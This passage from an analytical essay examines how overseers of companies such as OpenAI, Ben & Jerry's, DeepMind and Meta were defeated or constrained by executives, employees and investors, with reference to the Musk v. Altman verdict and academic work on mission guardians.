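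Microsoft's job offer made the threat to quit believable. Suppose an employee earns $500,000 a year and owns $2 million in shares. If the board wins and the investors leave, the shares may be worthless. Threatening to quit without another job would put the salary at risk too. With a job waiting at Microsoft, the employee risks almost nothing by signing the letter and may save the $2 million. Each signature strengthens the threat, which encourages other employees to sign.

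But not everyone signed for money, and even someone who agreed with the board's goals could have good reason to help defeat it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's servers. *Amoral Drift* cites an interview in which Altman acknowledged that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access. In the days after the dismissal, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them, around them". The American Bazaar reports that he explained at the trial that he had been reassuring customers they could count on Microsoft.

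Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He said he feared that employees would leave en masse and tried to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk or starting their own company. Even if that was his only aim, the job offer had the same effect on the board. Microsoft also had some say in choosing the new board. GeekWire reports that Microsoft executives exchanged messages with Altman about candidates.

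Altman said he was willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". A chief executive who can set that condition has a good deal of control over who oversees him, whatever the charter provides. Molo pointed out that Altman led both the company and the nonprofit that oversees it, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

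### What the jury decided

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, and award tens of billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

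The verdict protects OpenAI from Musk's claims, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It was not the jury's job to rule on whether the old board should have dismissed Altman, and the verdict does not settle which witnesses told the truth.

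### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

Fried and Reiter identify the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as the only company before OpenAI that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed mission guardians who could override them. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would hold nine of the 11 board seats. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who controlled the money, operations and staff.

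The two sides avoided an open fight for about 20 years. In 2008, by the directors' account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after they objected that closing it would conflict with the social mission.

In 2021 the directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to end sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. That July, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licence, which would expire at the end of 2022. Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel under that licence, could not stop sales in the settlements alone, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

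Unilever began to resist before the announcement was published. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had the statement include a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors had wanted a statement without that promise, but the employees who ran the website reported to the chief executive, so the directors could only send their objection to NBC News.

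In response to the announcement, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Israeli customers and the licensee went to court. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the company also published disappointing financial results around that time, so the boycott was not the only possible cause.

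In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the settlements, including the rights to its Hebrew name. Zinger, previously a licensee whose contract was about to expire, now owned the business. The directors' attempt to end the sales had led to their losing control over them.

The directors sued Unilever over the transfer and won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The settlement led to another lawsuit in 2024, in which the directors accused Unilever of blocking donations and statements about the conflict. Unilever denied it. In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity, saying that the trustees had resisted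 basic oversight.

Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes, so the formal independence that Unilever promised in 2000 may still have some legal force.

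Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and its charter called that mission "nonpartisan". The directors maintained that the decision was within their responsibilities. The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a related arbitration, so its account of who was at fault warrants some caution, but the sequence of events comes largely from court filings and news reports.

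### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind's founders tried and failed to create a board that could overrule Google. When they sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never disclosed its members. Because Google owned DeepMind, it had the final say over what DeepMind did with its research.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees about a plan to separate from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had considered a structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

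Google owned DeepMind and paid for its large losses, and the founders needed its signature, so it did not have to win a vote or a lawsuit. In April 2021, according to the *Journal*, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told employees that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Under the five-part test, that is not even oversight by outsiders, since Google's managers would be examining their own company.

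Google could reasonably argue that its shareholders had paid for the laboratory, and that a structure allowing DeepMind to withhold its discoveries could leave them funding research they could not use. Independence would have given more power to DeepMind's founders, who also wanted to build advanced AI, so it would not necessarily have made the laboratory more careful.

A later dispute shows how much the number of objectors matters. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations, *Time* reported. They did not get what they asked for, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. Google could ignore the letter because it faced much less pressure than OpenAI, where about 90% of the staff had threatened to leave within days and had job offers from another company.

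### Meta's Oversight Board and the rules of January 2025

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board, whose members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, published its first decisions in January 2021. Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so it can't immediately cut off the money if it dislikes a ruling.

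Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post unless doing so could break the law, and must consider applying the ruling to identical posts in similar circumstances. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta can reject as long as it responds publicly.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a court would force Meta to obey the board's rulings. Meta has generally complied, even in prominent cases. In May 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it open-ended. Facebook then set a limit of two years. But it had refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions about the case, and the board could not compel it to answer them.

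On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. It also loosened its restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and limited most automatic enforcement to the most serious violations. Meta argued that its systems were removing too much harmless material. It had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

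The board at first welcomed the plan to rethink fact-checking. In April, after examining the changes more closely, it criticized Meta for announcing them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The board recommended that Meta assess those effects and report on them. Meta kept the main changes.

That April, the board also ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer. But it did not oppose looser rules in every case, and it let Meta leave up two posts about transgender people that critics wanted removed.

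Meta could easily accept binding rulings because the board decides perhaps a few dozen cases a year, while a change in the general rules affects millions of posts a day. Meta let outsiders overrule it on particular posts but kept the more valuable power to write the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, could change those rules without anyone's permission.

### Ways to control a company without a vote

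The winning side did not simply outvote the overseer in any of these disputes. Google came closest to relying on its formal rights, since it owned DeepMind outright. The others also used means not set out in the company's charter.

| Means of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Threatening to leave together | OpenAI's employees |
| Offering the employees somewhere to go | Microsoft |
| Supplying money or computers that the organization needs | Microsoft at OpenAI, Google at DeepMind |
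| Limiting what the overseer learns | OpenAI's management, according to former directors; Facebook's refusal to answer questions |
| Controlling the public statement | Ben & Jerry's chief executive |
| Moving the disputed business out of reach | Unilever's deal with Zinger |
| Setting conditions for who comes next | Altman's demand for a new board |
| Keeping general rules outside the overseer's power | Meta |

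Some of these means can also help an overseer. If OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless Altman stayed away, the board would probably have won. A written right to information can make it harder for managers to withhold it from directors, and an overseer with its own money and spokesperson is harder to silence. But a contract can't stop skilled employees from finding other jobs, so an overseer that wants to challenge a popular chief executive needs to persuade the staff as well as secure enough votes.

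### Guardians who do too little or too much

*Amoral Drift* predicts that mission guardians will usually do too little. Its title comes from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a buyer who plans to pollute for profit, because their few shares won't decide the outcome. Managers who fear such a buyer start to pollute before any takeover happens. Over time, the company gives up its social aims even if many of its owners share them.

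OpenAI and Anthropic tried to solve this problem by protecting their boards from shareholders. According to *Amoral Drift*, the boards needed protection from employees and suppliers instead. The companies paid these groups with a share of future profits, and either group could stop the company from working by leaving or withdrawing its support. The legal duties are also uneven. At Anthropic, the company and large enough groups of shareholders can reportedly sue the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shareholders might sue trustees who harm the business, but would have little reason to sue those who allow something profitable and unsafe.

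Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. No one can replace self-appointed guardians, and they receive no reward tied to how well they serve the mission. A goal such as benefiting humanity is also so open-ended that almost any decision can seem to follow from it. Guardians can therefore harm investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think Anthropic's original termination clause reduced that risk.

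Ben & Jerry's fits this argument well, because the directors wanted the sales to stop and Unilever made them permanent. OpenAI fits it less clearly. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later started competing companies. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had also disbanded two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. But Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and their departures may have had other causes. No one has measured whether OpenAI would have been safer if the board had done nothing.

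Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but those directors might also never have challenged Altman, even if he had deserved it. The absence of a crisis therefore isn't good evidence that a board is doing its job. A public crisis is also much easier to see than a dangerous product that a cautious board quietly prevented.

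The two arguments also explain different parts of what happened at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may use their most drastic power, as the board did. The employees and the supplier whom *Amoral Drift* identifies then defeated the board, and that defeat can make other guardians more timid. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will act as their predecessors did, at least soon. They expect that OpenAI chose the new directors partly because they would behave differently, and they note that engineers could still take an abandoned project to a competitor. But they expect the risk to grow again in the long run as people and circumstances change.

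Both arguments predict that OpenAI's overseers will hold back in the near term. That is a problem for anyone relying on overseers to stop a dangerous release, because they can keep their formal powers but become unwilling to use them. OpenAI's current safety committee, however, can halt a launch without dismissing the chief executive, which is a less drastic step than the old board took. Employees may be less likely to revolt over a delay of a few weeks than over the loss of a leader they like.

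The overseers had more success when the company had less to lose by obeying them. Unilever kept a factory open in Vermont, and Meta removed the posts its Oversight Board told it to remove. The companies resisted much harder when the dispute was about who ran OpenAI, who owned DeepMind's discoveries, or what billions of people could post. This pattern is plausible, but it is based on a handful of disputes.

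Four cases are far too few to show how often overseers lose, and disputes that become public are not typical. Suppose overseers and executives disagree 100 times. They settle 95 of the disputes in private, and the overseers get their way in 60 of those. The other five become public fights, and the overseers lose four. Someone who saw only the public fights would think overseers lose 80% of the time, although they won 61 of the 100. The true figures could also be much worse for overseers, since some may never object.

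The cases also can't show how an AI company would respond to a specific, well-documented danger, because none of them was about whether to release a model that had failed a safety test. A committee that could show employees a failed test might keep the support of far more of them than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, when the directors gave little explanation except that they had lost confidence in Altman.
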